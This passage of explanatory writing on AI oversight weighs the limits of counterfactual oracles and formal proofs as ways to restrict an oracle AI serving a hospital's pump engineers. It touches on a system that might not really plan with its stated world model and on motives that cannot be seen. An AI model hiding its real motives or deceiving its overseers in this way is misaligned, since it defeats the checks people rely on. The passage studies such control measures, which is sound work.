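The main drawbacks of a counterfactual oracle are lost answers and slow learning. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred. To collect 1,000 scored answers, the pump team would have to ask 100,000 questions, which would take twenty years at twenty questions a working day. If half the answers were erased, the team would need only about five months. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this loss by erasing answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read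 every answer, but they have to trust that the system really plans with that model.

Counterfactual oracles also work only for questions with a measurable outcome. They can forecast how many pumps will fail, because a machine can count the failures. To learn whether a new treatment works, doctors would have to commit to trying it whenever an erasure hid the answer, and they might then give patients a treatment the oracle had predicted would fail.

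Formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Hales reports that one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, whereas Anthropic's model needed 11 days to produce one for Fermat's Last Theorem. Formal proofs still require people who can write and read exact statements, and many important questions have no exact statement. For example, the engineers can define an overdose precisely, but they can't precisely define what it would mean for the hospital to be safe with the oracle connected to its network.

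Under any of these restrictions, the oracle couldn't explain in its own words why a pump stopped, answer follow-up questions and suggest something nobody had considered. A human expert does all this every day, and the hospital probably bought the oracle to do the same. To get that kind of help, the engineers have to read ordinary prose from a system whose motives they can't see.
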